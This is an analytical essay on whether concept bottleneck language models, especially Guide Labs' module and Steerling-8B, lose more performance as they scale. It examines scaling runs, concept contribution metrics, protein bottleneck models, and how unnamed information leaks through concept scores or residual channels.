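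The cost in the toy model also depends heavily on how fast usefulness falls with rank. The Pythia loss curve implies that frequency falls with an exponent of about 1.08. Michaud and colleagues checked this more directly by grouping 10,000 tokens according to whether the smallest Pythia model seemed to use the same parts of its network to predict them. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, which they consider consistent with 1.08 because the method is uncertain by at least 0.2. But with an exponent of 1.24, the loss left after n skills would be n^(−0.24), and the cost of the sharp cutoff would never exceed 0.08, compared with 0.35 in the table.

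*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds a related weakness. If the frequency exponent is exactly 1, the model predicts that loss doesn't improve with size, contrary to observation. A variant in which networks learn skills strictly in sequence has the same problem. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that power-law frequencies also occur outside language, in the board positions of Connect Four and Pentago.

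### Adding features or separating them

A more serious challenge is that larger models may mostly represent the same features more cleanly rather than add rare ones. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a small network to compress many features into m dimensions and then recover them, controlling how much the features overlapped. With little overlap, the network kept only the most common features. Its loss depended on the total frequency of the features it dropped, the same form as in the ranked-skills model.

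With strong overlap, the network represented every feature, and its errors came from interference between them. When many directions share m dimensions, the typical squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m, so doubling the width roughly halves the loss. This relationship held for a wide range of feature frequencies. Four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, matched the strong-overlap case. The part of their loss that depended on size scaled as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1.

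If named concepts behave like the features in this experiment, a small unconstrained model already represents most of what a fixed vocabulary leaves out, though imprecisely. Most of the loss from using a fixed vocabulary would then already appear in small models. Suppose interference removes a tenth of a feature's value at a width of 1,000 and a hundredth at a width of 10,000. Compared with the unconstrained model, a model that left the feature out would lose 90% of the feature's full value at the smaller width and 99% at the larger one. The loss would grow very little at greater widths.

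But the evidence from real models is narrower. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and examined only the output layer, so they didn't observe abstract concepts. They attribute skill learning mainly to the earlier layers, which they didn't model and which they expect to matter more in models above 70 billion parameters. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, the researchers expect the gains from reduced overlap to end once a model's width equals the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Any later growth in the gap would need another explanation, and the ranked-skills account could still provide one.

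A bottleneck can also become more costly without any discrete skills. In the word-prediction model of Enoch and Dohmatob, where every word has a random code, the cost disappears once the bottleneck is as wide as the number of different words in the training text. For narrower bottlenecks, it depends on how quickly word frequency falls with rank:

- If the exponent is above 1, the cost depends on the width of the bottleneck and hardly changes as more rare words enter the vocabulary.
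- If the exponent is exactly 1, the cost is proportional to log(d/N)/log d, where d is the number of words and N the width. For a width of 33,732, this factor is about 0.25 with a million words and 0.50 with a billion.
- If the exponent is below 1, a bottleneck much narrower than the vocabulary loses nearly all the benefit of the unrestricted model.

Enoch and Dohmatob used two collections of real text, with exponents of 0.935 and 0.944, just inside the least favourable case. They distinguish between giving a model more capacity for the same problem and making the problem larger. Random codes can't stand in for named concepts, but the distinction also matters for the information bound, because the gap tends to a fixed limit only if the problem stays the same. If AI systems take on more varied work with the same list of concepts, I(Y;X|C) can itself increase.

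### Whether the useful tail lacks names

The toy model assumes that skills outside the list have no names, but a vocabulary can also omit things that people could easily name. The way Madsen and colleagues built their library suggests that it omits many of these. They had a language model describe 44 million passages with short tags, which produced about 14 million different tags. Only about a million of these appeared more than 15 times, so many rare things had been put into words. Most of the reduction to 33,732 concepts came from grouping similar tags and merging near-duplicates.

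They also discarded about 17,000 of 80,000 groups as incoherent. These groups are weak evidence of concepts without names, because tags can end up together through shared wording alone. The procedure couldn't have revealed such concepts anyway, because the language model described each passage in words, and a distinction that has no words would have left no tag.

The library's larger omissions may be in common skills such as grammar. All but 126 of its entries describe what a text is about, and the rest cover tone, references to demographic groups and matters relevant to alignment. The training labels apply to whole passages, typically of 150 to 256 tokens. Knowing that a passage is about state elections does little to help a model predict whether the next token is a comma or a verb. A model limited to these concepts would probably do worse on ordinary grammar at every size, which is closer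 to the constant-share pattern than to the sharp cutoff. Grammarians have names for many of the missing distinctions, so a large loss in performance with this library wouldn't show that people lack the necessary concepts.

### Whether named concepts can stand in for unnamed ones

The information bound counts a distinction as missing only if no combination of the named concepts recovers it. If every pair of the toy model's 33,732 concepts captured one further useful skill, in order of usefulness, the cutoff would move to rank 569 million. The cost at a billion skills would drop from 0.23 to less than 0.01, and the eventual limit from 0.35 to 0.13. That assumption is far too generous, because most pairs of concepts are unrelated, but it shows that the number of named concepts is a poor guide to how soon a vocabulary runs out.

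The output layer in Madsen and colleagues' design can combine concepts only by addition, so each active concept adds to the scores of certain tokens. If one concept raises the scores of capital cities and another raises the scores of French places, "Paris" gets both increases and scores highest without needing its own concept. Addition fails on Michaud and colleagues' odd-or-even puzzles, where no single digit gives any information about the answer.

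## Concept bottleneck models trained at several sizes

The most direct way to test whether a concept bottleneck reduces performance more as models grow is to train the same model with and without one at several sizes and compare the gaps. Guide Labs ran the main experiment of this kind, and Madsen and colleagues rely on it when they claim that the constraint adds a small, fixed offset. The experiment shows that a bottleneck with a bypass can scale well over a modest range of compute, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens beyond that range.

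### How the Guide Labs module works

The Guide Labs module sits between a language model's last internal state, h, and the output layer, which gives every possible token a score. It rewrites h as a sum of three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, comes from the named concepts. A small network takes h as input and estimates the probability that each of the 33,732 concepts is present. Each concept also has a direction, a list of numbers as long as h, which the model learns during training. k is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its concept's estimated probability. The second part, u, is computed the same way from 101,196 unnamed concepts, whose meanings the model develops on its own. The residual, ε, is what remains of h after subtracting k and u.

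Because the output layer is linear, each token's score is the sum of contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual. Suppose the token "goal" scores 4.6, with 3.0 from the named concepts, 1.2 from the unnamed ones and 0.4 from the residual. If a concept for football contributes 2.1 of the 3.0, setting it to zero and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the score by exactly 2.1.

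The residual also ensures that the three parts add up to the original state, so the output layer still receives all the information in that state in normal use. Madsen and colleagues encourage the model to rely on concepts by adding three terms to the usual prediction loss during training.

The first term rewards the model for detecting the labelled concepts. The labels apply to whole passages, so the model has to turn its values for single tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

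1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − k_T)

Here k₁ to k_T are one concept's values at the T tokens of the passage. Values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 at three tokens give 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 0.68. A high value at one token is enough to make the result high, and the model has to learn on its own which token that should be.

The second term trains the unnamed concepts to rebuild the part of h that the correct named concepts leave out, which keeps the residual small. The third term penalises correlation between k and u to discourage the unnamed concepts from duplicating the named ones.

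Two further measures are used during training. One randomly drops parts of the residual so that the model can't depend on it completely. The other replaces the model's predicted concept values with the labelled ones, always at first, about half the time later, and never by the end. This replacement is meant to limit leakage, because the prediction loss can't distort concept values that come from the labels.

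After building the concept library from tagged passages, Guide Labs trained a classifier based on a text model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to label about 11 billion passages automatically. Labelling with a classifier of this size takes roughly 2% as much compute as training the 8-billion-parameter model.

The quality of the labels matters more. A language model judge rated how well each predicted concept fitted its passage on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.94 on passages the classifier hadn't trained on, compared with 3.50 for concepts derived from the original tags. Human raters scored matched samples about 0.4 points higher than the judge did. Noisy labels could make a model worse even if its vocabulary were perfect, and the experiments don't separate this effect from the effect of an imperfect vocabulary.

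The library's names did better in a small human study. Nine annotators looked at the words most typical of 100 concepts, without seeing the names, and found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and an incoherent one in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, the library's names scored 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted the words, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators.

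### The scaling runs

Madsen and colleagues tested the module on two kinds of language model. Autoregressive models predict each token from those before it. Diffusion models learn to restore randomly hidden tokens, and the Guide Labs version works through a text in blocks of 64 tokens. Each kind had one version with the module and one without, both trained on the same data with the same optimiser settings.

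The team trained each version at four compute budgets, with four to six model sizes per budget. Smaller models got more text so that total compute stayed about the same. The team then fitted a curve to the results for each budget to find the lowest loss available. The loss exponent is the slope of a straight line through the four lowest losses on logarithmic axes.

| Model | Range of compute budgets (operations) | Loss exponent | Reduction in loss from ten times the compute |
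|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.060 | 13% |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ | −0.070 | 15% |
| Diffusion | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.053 | 11% |
| Diffusion with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ | −0.072 | 15% |

Loss falls faster with the module in both cases, and the 90% intervals for the exponents don't overlap within either pair. Taken literally, these exponents imply that the constrained models are catching up and would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

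Madsen and colleagues advise against that reading because the library takes up the largest share of training compute in the smallest models, which makes the curve steeper. Applying their formula for training compute to the model sizes they list shows how quickly that share shrinks as models grow.

| Parameters without the module | Module's share of all parameters | Extra operations per token |
|---|---|---|
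| 10 million | 89% | 191% |
| 85 million | 55% | 52% |
| 400 million | 26% | 19% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% | 10% |
| 5 billion | 5% | 4% |
| 8 billion (Steerling-8B) | 4% | 3% |

At the smallest size, a model with the module needs almost three times as many operations per token as one without it, so it trains on about a third as much text for the same compute. This alone would make the penalty shrink as models grow.

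The savings in operations probably don't explain the whole difference in slope. Over the 31-fold range of the concept models, changing the exponent from −0.060 to −0.070 reduces their loss by about 3.5% relative to the ordinary models. If the best size had grown from 85 million to 1.5 billion parameters over that range, the savings would account for a reduction of about 2%. The rest could come from small models making poor use of their parameters, as Madsen and colleagues suggest, or from errors in fitting lines to only four points.

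### Whether the offset is fixed

The offset that Madsen and colleagues describe as fixed is the difference between the exponents. The difference in loss isn't fixed, because a constant difference in exponents makes the ratio of the two losses change with every increase in compute. In their data, the penalty shrank over the range they tested, for reasons that should fade as the library becomes a small part of the model. After that, the penalty could level off, disappear or start to grow. Closing even a constant gap in nats would take increasing amounts of compute.

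The tested budgets cover a narrow range for a question about the long run. Within each family, the highest budget is 17 times the lowest for ordinary models and 31 times for concept models. That is at most one and a half orders of magnitude, although the summary of the work gives the figure as three. As in the toy model of ranked skills, a vocabulary that lacked names only for rare skills might not reduce performance at all over such a range.

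Steerling-8B used about 246 times as much compute as the highest of these budgets, but it extends the range only for the diffusion model with concepts. Its loss was 2.72 nats. The straight-line fit behind the exponents in the table predicted 2.25, and a fit with a floor on the loss predicted 2.61.

The straight line fails at larger scale, so its exponent of −0.072 doesn't hold there. The line's prediction implies a loss of about 3.34 nats at the highest small budget, and a drop from there to 2.72 gives an exponent of only about −0.038. This is shallower than the ordinary diffusion models' −0.053, but those models might have flattened just as much if anyone had trained them that far. Steerling-8B also used a different mixture of text and a training schedule that later proved harmful, so its higher loss may have nothing to do with the vocabulary.

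An error of 0.11 nats is small for such a long extrapolation, but it is more than twice the 0.05-nat gap that was equivalent to a 1.4-fold difference in compute in the earlier example. The prediction also covers only the constrained model, and the penalty depends on how well an unconstrained one would have done. For ordinary diffusion models, the fitted floor is 2.66 nats. If that were exact, an otherwise identical model without the module could be at most 0.06 nats better than Steerling-8B. But the 90% interval for the floor runs from 1.95 to 2.84 nats, so the penalty could be anywhere from zero to several tenths of a nat.

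Another weakness of the diffusion results is that a diffusion model's loss can only be estimated. Four estimation methods gave the ordinary diffusion models exponents between −0.039 and −0.071, and floors between 1.9 and 3.4 nats. Both models in each pair used the same method, so the comparison within a pair is fair, but the size of the difference may depend on the method. The autoregressive pair avoids this problem because its loss is exact, but its results cover only the small budgets.

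At 8 billion parameters, the comparison is between Steerling-8B and six models of similar size from other developers, not a matching model trained in the same way. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, and the six models averaged 57.8%. It beat Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but was well behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). According to Madsen and colleagues, the six models used between 2 and 16 times as much training compute as Steerling-8B.

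The closest match to Steerling-8B in design is LLaDA 8B, another diffusion model, which averaged 61.8%. LLaDA 8B led by about 20 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 26 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Steerling-8B did slightly better on PIQA and ARC-Challenge, which test everyday and scientific reasoning. Steerling-8B's developers found after the main training run that they had included too little mathematics and code, so much of the gap may come from the training data.

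After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% and LLaDA 54.7% on a partly different set of tests. This wider gap is just as hard to attribute to the module, because the models' instruction tuning also differed.

The main training run of Steerling-8B took about 161,000 hours on A100 processors, and training a twin would take nearly as many. At the same efficiency, a run at the largest of the small compute budgets would take less than a hundredth of that, so outside groups could feasibly repeat the small-scale experiments. Independent runs would be valuable because Guide Labs builds this kind of model and produced all of these figures itself.

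### Whether the named concepts keep their meaning

A small penalty would be of little use if the named concepts no longer matched their names. Guide Labs therefore tracked four measures of how well the module works. Concept loss measures errors in detecting the named concepts, and independence loss measures how strongly the named and unnamed parts are correlated. Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from named and unnamed concepts rather than the residual. Alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words each concept promotes match its name.

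All four measures improved with compute in both kinds of model. In Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), fits to the small models based on compute alone explained 49% to 75% of the variation between runs, while fits that treated model size and the amount of text separately explained 62% to 94%. Larger models were mainly better at detecting concepts and keeping the two parts independent, while more text mainly improved alignment.

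| Measure | Better when | Predicted from compute alone | Predicted from size and text | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Alignment (1 to 5) | higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs reports that independence loss was better than predicted, which is true of the prediction from compute alone. But the loss was about two and a half times what the more detailed fit predicted, and the same post presents that fit as the better description.

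The concept loss is small partly because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. The classifier assigned about eight concepts per passage in its own test. If the training labels are similarly sparse, a detector that gave every concept the same low probability, regardless of the text, would score about 0.0023. The published values are rounded to 0.002, so they show little about how well Steerling-8B recognises individual concepts.

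Alignment is easier to interpret. A rating of 3.77 lies between partial agreement with the name and agreement with minor noise. The compute-only fit for diffusion models levels off at 3.92, so more compute may improve alignment only slightly with this design. However, the uncertainty in that fit extends to the maximum rating of 5.

Alignment can also change without affecting performance. In a test with 1.5-billion-parameter models, Madsen and colleagues compared two schedules for replacing the models' concept values with the labelled ones. Alignment reached about 3.7 when they kept replacing the values half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when they phased out the replacement early. Prediction loss and benchmark scores were the same in both cases. A small drop in performance therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's concept directions match their names.

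A problem also appeared in the full training run that had not appeared in the small tests. The named and unnamed parts stayed nearly independent for the first two thirds of the run, but then their correlation rose sharply. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to two schedules that coincided, so that the model had to restore text with most of its tokens hidden while receiving fewer correct concept values. A second, shorter stage of training with a revised penalty lowered the independence loss from 1.91 to 1.55. The schedules may have caused the problem rather than the model's size, but it shows that small runs don't reliably predict how the module behaves in a long one.

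The concepts also gave less control over the model than the design was meant to provide. To steer the model towards a concept, Madsen and colleagues added that concept's direction to the model's internal states at several layers. A judge then gave the resulting text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for quality. They tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts after the main training run and compared it with describing the concept in the prompt.

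Steering expressed the concepts slightly more strongly than prompting (1.07 against 0.91), but text quality was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. The model's training had not included such interventions, so the second stage included short phases that taught it to respond to them. Steering's scores then rose to 1.25 for concept strength and 1.06 for quality. The combined score was 1.15, about equal to prompting's score before the extra training.

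In a separate test, these phases barely changed results on five benchmarks. Teaching the model to respond to its concepts therefore seems to do little harm to performance, but it requires additional data with labels on single tokens.

### Evidence from other bottlenecks

An earlier version of the Guide Labs module gave similar results for performance. In 2025, Ismail and colleagues trained autoregressive and diffusion models at three sizes, with and without the module. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was almost the same with and without it throughout training, especially for the larger models. Concept detection stayed level across the three sizes, whereas the later work, which used a different measure, found that it improved with size.

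The design described in 2025 has no residual, so its output layer receives only the named and unnamed concepts. This makes the near-identical results more striking, but also harder to reconcile with the later work, where removing the residual from a 1.5-billion-parameter model clearly hurt its performance. Other parts of the design may have changed in between.

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues presented CB-LLMs, which are concept bottleneck language models, at the ICLR conference in 2025. According to Madsen and colleagues, Sun's team had ChatGPT propose concepts for three datasets. In SST2 and Yelp Polarity, the task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and in AG News it is to sort articles into world, sport, business and technology news. Choosing among four categories takes only two bits of information, and the categories are already human concepts, so a list of concepts written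 for such a task can easily cover what matters, as the clinical concepts did for the knee x-rays. Good accuracy on these datasets would therefore be weak evidence of how well a concept bottleneck model can predict open-ended text, however large the model.

*Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes concept bottleneck models trained with 24 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. The models learn to fill in hidden amino acids, the units that make up a protein. Their 718 concepts are properties of the whole protein, including the organism it comes from, its biological function and how strongly it repels water. A separate part with no named concepts carries information about each position, and a linear layer predicts the hidden amino acids from the concepts and this information.

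The researchers compared their models with two families that have no concept layer, LBSTER and ESM2. They measured perplexity on 10,000 antibodies, where lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats, so the natural logarithm of the ratio between two perplexities gives the gap in loss.

| Parameters | Bottleneck | LBSTER | ESM2 | Gap to LBSTER (nats) | Gap to ESM2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
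| 24 million | 4.29 | 8.20 | – | −0.65 | – |
| 150 million | 3.20 | 2.97 | 4.84 | +0.07 | −0.41 |
| 650 million | 2.48 | – | 3.41 | – | −0.32 |
| 3 billion | 2.50 | – | 3.01 | – | −0.19 |

A negative gap means the bottleneck model did better. Ismail and colleagues conclude that the concept layer does not significantly reduce performance, and suggest that learning biophysical concepts might even help. The figures at any single size are compatible with that.

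However, the bottleneck model does worse relative to the other models as size increases, in every comparison. It performs much better than LBSTER at 24 million parameters but slightly worse at 150 million. Its lead over ESM2 shrinks by more than half between 150 million and 3 billion parameters. The bottleneck model stops improving after 650 million parameters, while ESM2 continues to improve. We would expect this pattern if named concepts helped small models learn but held larger ones back.

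The evidence for that interpretation is weak. ESM2 comes from another developer and was trained differently, so the shrinking gap may reflect its data or training length. The test covers only antibodies, and one very poor result for the smallest LBSTER model accounts for most of the first change. Undertraining the 3-billion-parameter bottleneck model would produce the same plateau as an inadequate vocabulary.

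Two further comparisons avoid the difference in training data. Ismail and colleagues used the same proteins and concepts to train two other kinds of model, which receive concept values as an input. At 24 million parameters, the bottleneck was 0.06 nats better than one kind and 0.05 nats worse than the other. At 150 million, it was worse than both, by 0.20 and 0.16 nats respectively. The other models had an advantage because they were given some of the true concept values during the test, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend. But the bottleneck did relatively worse at the larger size, which is the opposite of the direction in the Guide Labs experiments. Training an ordinary model on the same proteins at 650 million and 3 billion parameters would show whether this continues.

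## How bottlenecks let unnamed information through

Information that the named concepts don't cover can still pass through a bottleneck, either by leakage, where the concept scores also encode it, or through an explicit residual channel that bypasses the concepts. Both can keep the measured performance loss from the constraint low at every model size, even as the vocabulary becomes less adequate.

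### How a wing colour can carry a species

Suppose again that two equally common species of bird share all their attributes, including red wings, so the attributes alone leave a loss of 0.69 nats per photograph. The first network receives the photograph and may be able to tell the species apart. If so, it can give "red wing" a score of 0.71 for species A and 0.74 for species B. A person who reads either score will correctly conclude that the wing is probably red.

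The output layer can recover the species by giving the score a large weight. With a weight of 200 and a threshold of 0.725, the log-odds of species B are 200 × (0.74 − 0.725) = 3 for one bird and −3 for the other. The model then assigns 95% probability to the right species for each bird, and the loss falls to 0.05 nats.

Training does little to discourage this code. The usual penalty on a concept score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. Averaged over the two species, this penalty is 0.3218 nats with the code and 0.3216 nats if both birds score 0.725. The code therefore raises the concept penalty by 0.0002 nats, while it reduces the species-prediction penalty by 0.64 nats, about 3,000 times as much. One score can also carry more than one such distinction. If the output layer can tell apart values that differ in the third decimal place, a single attribute's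 score can take enough values to identify any of the 200 species.

The harm becomes visible when a user corrects a score. Both species have red wings, so the user may set "red wing" to 1. The evidence for species B is then 200 × 0.275 = 55, and the model classifies every such bird as species B with certainty. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that such corrections can lower accuracy because the user supplies only what the name means, while the prediction also depended on the hidden information.

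### Early demonstrations and random words

Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021. One of their tests used only two concepts, whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. The scores for these concepts still helped to separate odd from even among the other digits, although neither concept applied to them. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues linked leakage to incomplete sets of concepts. They proposed restricting concepts to yes-or-no values and adding a separate side channel for information the concepts missed.

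In 2023, Yan and colleagues studied classifiers that score an image against a list of phrases and predict its class from those scores. With long lists, attributes written by a language model did hardly better than random words, so the names may matter little.

Linear algebra explains why this can happen. The model that compares images with phrases turns each image and phrase into a list of d numbers. If z is the image's list and the rows of a matrix W are the lists for N phrases, the scores are s = Wz. When N is at least d and the phrases are varied enough, z can be calculated exactly from s, so a linear layer that receives the scores can compute anything that a linear layer could compute from z. If d is 512, for example, 512 sufficiently varied random words are enough. The meaning of the words matters only when there are too few of them to preserve everything in z. Yan and colleagues found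 that 32 well-chosen attributes came close to the accuracy of thousands on the bird photographs.

High accuracy with a long list of concepts is therefore weak evidence that the model is using what the concepts mean. Testing an equally long list of random words as a control would show how much of the accuracy depends on the concepts' meaning.

### Measuring leakage

The accuracy of the concept scores doesn't reveal leakage, since 0.71 and 0.74 both count as a correct "yes". Overall performance doesn't reveal it either, because the leaked information can improve predictions. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that gets better at recognising men by storing the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

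The simplest measure is surplus accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* defines leakage as

Λ = max(accuracy with predicted concepts − best possible accuracy with true concepts, 0)

The jointly trained bird classifier has an accuracy of 80.1%. If the best possible accuracy were the 37.5% that Saralajew and colleagues obtained from the annotators' records, Λ would be about 43 percentage points, but this value is as uncertain as the 37.5%. Λ can also miss leakage entirely, because a model that detects concepts badly but leaks a lot of information may stay below the best possible accuracy and get a score of zero.

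A second test, from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, uses the few concepts that should be useless because their true values correlate most weakly with the answer. It trains one simple classifier on those true values and another on the predicted values for the same concepts. If the second classifier does better, the predicted values contain information that the concepts' names don't account for.

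Other measures use information theory. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies two of them to four designs. Concept-task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than the concept's true value does. Inter-concept leakage applies the same idea to pairs of concepts: it is the amount by which the information shared between two predicted values exceeds that shared between the true ones.

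| Design | How it uses concepts | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | One score per concept | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | A list of numbers per concept | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | A probability distribution per concept | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | Predicts the answer from the image | 0.002 | 0.000 |

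The figures come from one training run per design, so small differences mean little. The higher values for the second and third designs fit a criticism in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Concept embedding models were meant to ease the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but richer representations of each concept also tend to leak more information.

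The energy-based design has almost no leakage because its answer doesn't come from its concepts. A leakage score is therefore meaningful only if we also measure what bypasses the concepts.

Both measures can also miss a code spread over several concepts. Suppose the third decimal of "red wing" records the result of a coin toss, and the third decimal of "hooked beak" records the same result for species A and the opposite result for species B. Neither score alone contains any information about the species. If the species are equally common, the scores also contain no information about each other, and both leakage measures are zero. But comparing the two scores identifies the species with certainty. A linear output layer can't make that comparison, but a network with further layers after the bottleneck can.

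### The residual in Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B gains less from leaking information through its concepts, because its residual channel restores whatever the concepts leave out. Madsen and colleagues tested what happens without this channel by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose output layer received only the named and unnamed concepts. Its validation loss was higher throughout training than with the residual. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage from four options, its accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over chance.

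Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because of this loss and because they were uncertain "how that cost would compound at larger scale". The fixed offset they report is for a model with the bypass, and they explicitly left open whether the loss from a stricter bottleneck grows with scale.

However, the test doesn't isolate the accuracy lost to an inadequate vocabulary. To save parameters, the design confines the directions of all 101,196 unnamed concepts to a space of 256 dimensions, while the internal state of the 1.5-billion-parameter model has 2,304. Without the residual, everything outside those 256 dimensions has to pass through the named concepts. Some of the lost accuracy may come from squeezing the unnamed part into too small a space. This might also be why the 2025 design by Ismail and colleagues did so well without a residual, since they describe a separate learned direction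 for each unnamed concept and mention no such compression.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the finished model, reports a milder result from a different test, in which dropping the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The larger model may depend less on its residual, but the difference could also come from the tests. Guide Labs removed the residual after training, whereas the smaller model was trained without it. Multiple-choice benchmarks are also less sensitive than loss, because they only require the right option to score highest. Both tests left the unnamed concepts in place.

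### What "concept contribution" counts

The unnamed concepts also complicate the measure called concept contribution. For each predicted token, Madsen and colleagues calculate

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

where each term is the size of that part's contribution to the token's score. The average for Steerling-8B was 0.876 before instruction tuning. In the earlier example, the token "goal" received 3.0 from named concepts, 1.2 from unnamed ones and 0.4 from the residual, which gives a concept contribution of 91%. If the named concepts had supplied 1.2 and the unnamed ones 3.0, the result would be the same. A value of 0.876 is compatible with any named share from zero to 87.6%, so it can't tell us how much of the model's output depends on human concepts.

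The training method makes a high concept contribution easy to achieve without the named concepts, because the unnamed part learns to rebuild whatever is missing from them. If the named concepts' directions had almost no length, the unnamed part would learn to rebuild nearly the whole state, and concept contribution could still approach 1.

The other three measures could look good as well. The model could still detect the named concepts accurately. The named and unnamed parts would be nearly uncorrelated because the named part would be close to zero. The words each concept promotes most would still match its name, because their order doesn't depend on the length of the concept's direction. Nothing suggests Steerling-8B is such an extreme case, but the four measures wouldn't rule it out.

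Using absolute values can also understate the role of the residual. If the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, concept contribution is 90%. But removing the residual would halve the final score, from 2 to 1.

Concept contribution can change without affecting performance. When Madsen and colleagues compressed the design's unnamed directions into 256 dimensions, concept contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80, but loss and benchmark scores stayed the same. Raising the number of unnamed concepts from three to five per named one had no measurable effect.

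Many of the unnamed concepts are familiar to people. Examples in Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) include British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, numbers written as words, and typing errors. Guide Labs identified them afterwards by looking at the words each direction promotes. On a coherence score computed from the model's representations, most unnamed concepts scored between 0.20 and 0.30 and most named ones between 0.35 and 0.45. As with the grammar missing from the library, a model can rely heavily on the unnamed part even when people already have the concepts it uses.

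### Softmax linear units

An earlier attempt to make language models easier to interpret ran into a similar problem. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic replaced the activation function, which determines how strongly each neuron responds to its input, with a softmax linear unit (SoLU). SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's share in a softmax, which gives most of the total to the largest inputs. This favours features that use a single neuron over features spread across many.

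In a layer of eight neurons, for example, if one neuron receives an input of 4 and the others receive 0, that neuron outputs about 3.5. If four neurons each receive 1 and the rest receive 0, each of the four outputs only about 0.18. Training with this function therefore strongly favors giving each important feature its own neuron.

More neurons became readable, but the model performed worse. The researchers restored its performance by adding a normalisation step, which rescales the whole layer's outputs to a standard size after the activation function. In the example, the pattern spread over four neurons is about a tenth as strong as the single-neuron pattern before normalisation and equally strong after it. Features that the activation function had mostly suppressed could therefore influence the output again.

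The researchers suspected that this had happened. They thought many features the model needed were still spread across neurons and had become harder to study than in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the neurons' outputs before the normalisation step could overlook these features and believe they understood the whole model.

SoLU had no list of named concepts, so it is evidence about a structural constraint rather than a vocabulary. It also doesn't prove that readable neurons require hidden features, since normalisation can help training in other ways. But it is a reason for caution when a change restores a constrained model's performance, because the change may have let information bypass the constraint again.

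### Whether leakage should grow with capability

Leakage depends on which distinctions the network before the bottleneck can make. If a weak network can't tell species A from species B, it can't leak that difference through the wing score. A stronger network makes more distinctions that the vocabulary lacks, so a strict bottleneck would reduce its performance more, but the network also has more information that could leak. These two effects could cancel out, keeping the measured performance gap constant even though the named concepts accounted for less and less of the performance.

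More capable networks may also produce more precise scores, which would let one score carry finer distinctions. If random variation in the wing score has a standard deviation of 0.03, the code of 0.71 for one species and 0.74 for the other identifies the right species 69% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the code is right 93% of the time.

There are also reasons to expect less leakage through named scores. With a fixed vocabulary, wider networks have fewer named scores for each dimension of their internal state. The Guide Labs library has about 105 concepts per dimension in the smallest model and 8 in Steerling-8B, so the scores in Steerling-8B have less spare room relative to the state they would have to carry. An open bypass also makes leakage less useful, because unnamed information can reach the output without distorting any named score.

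No study appears to have measured leakage directly at several model sizes. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that leakage depends significantly on the number of input features and concepts, but tested this mostly on synthetic data. These numbers also describe the size of the problem rather than the capability of the network that solves it.

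The closest evidence from language models comes from Ismail and colleagues, who asked whether larger networks would route information around the concept module. They found that the module's representations became less correlated with the residual as models grew. They also trained probes to detect named concepts, which worked better on the module's representations than on the residual at every model size.

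These results are reassuring about where information on the named concepts is stored. Leakage is the reverse problem, in which the named scores contain information about something else. A network could pass both tests even if the third decimal of its "red wing" score encoded the species. A newer result for Steerling-8B doesn't rule out leakage either. When Guide Labs compared passages that contain a concept with passages that don't, the model gave the higher score to the passage with the concept 96.2% of the time. Small differences in score among the passages that contain the concept could encode other information and would hardly affect that figure.

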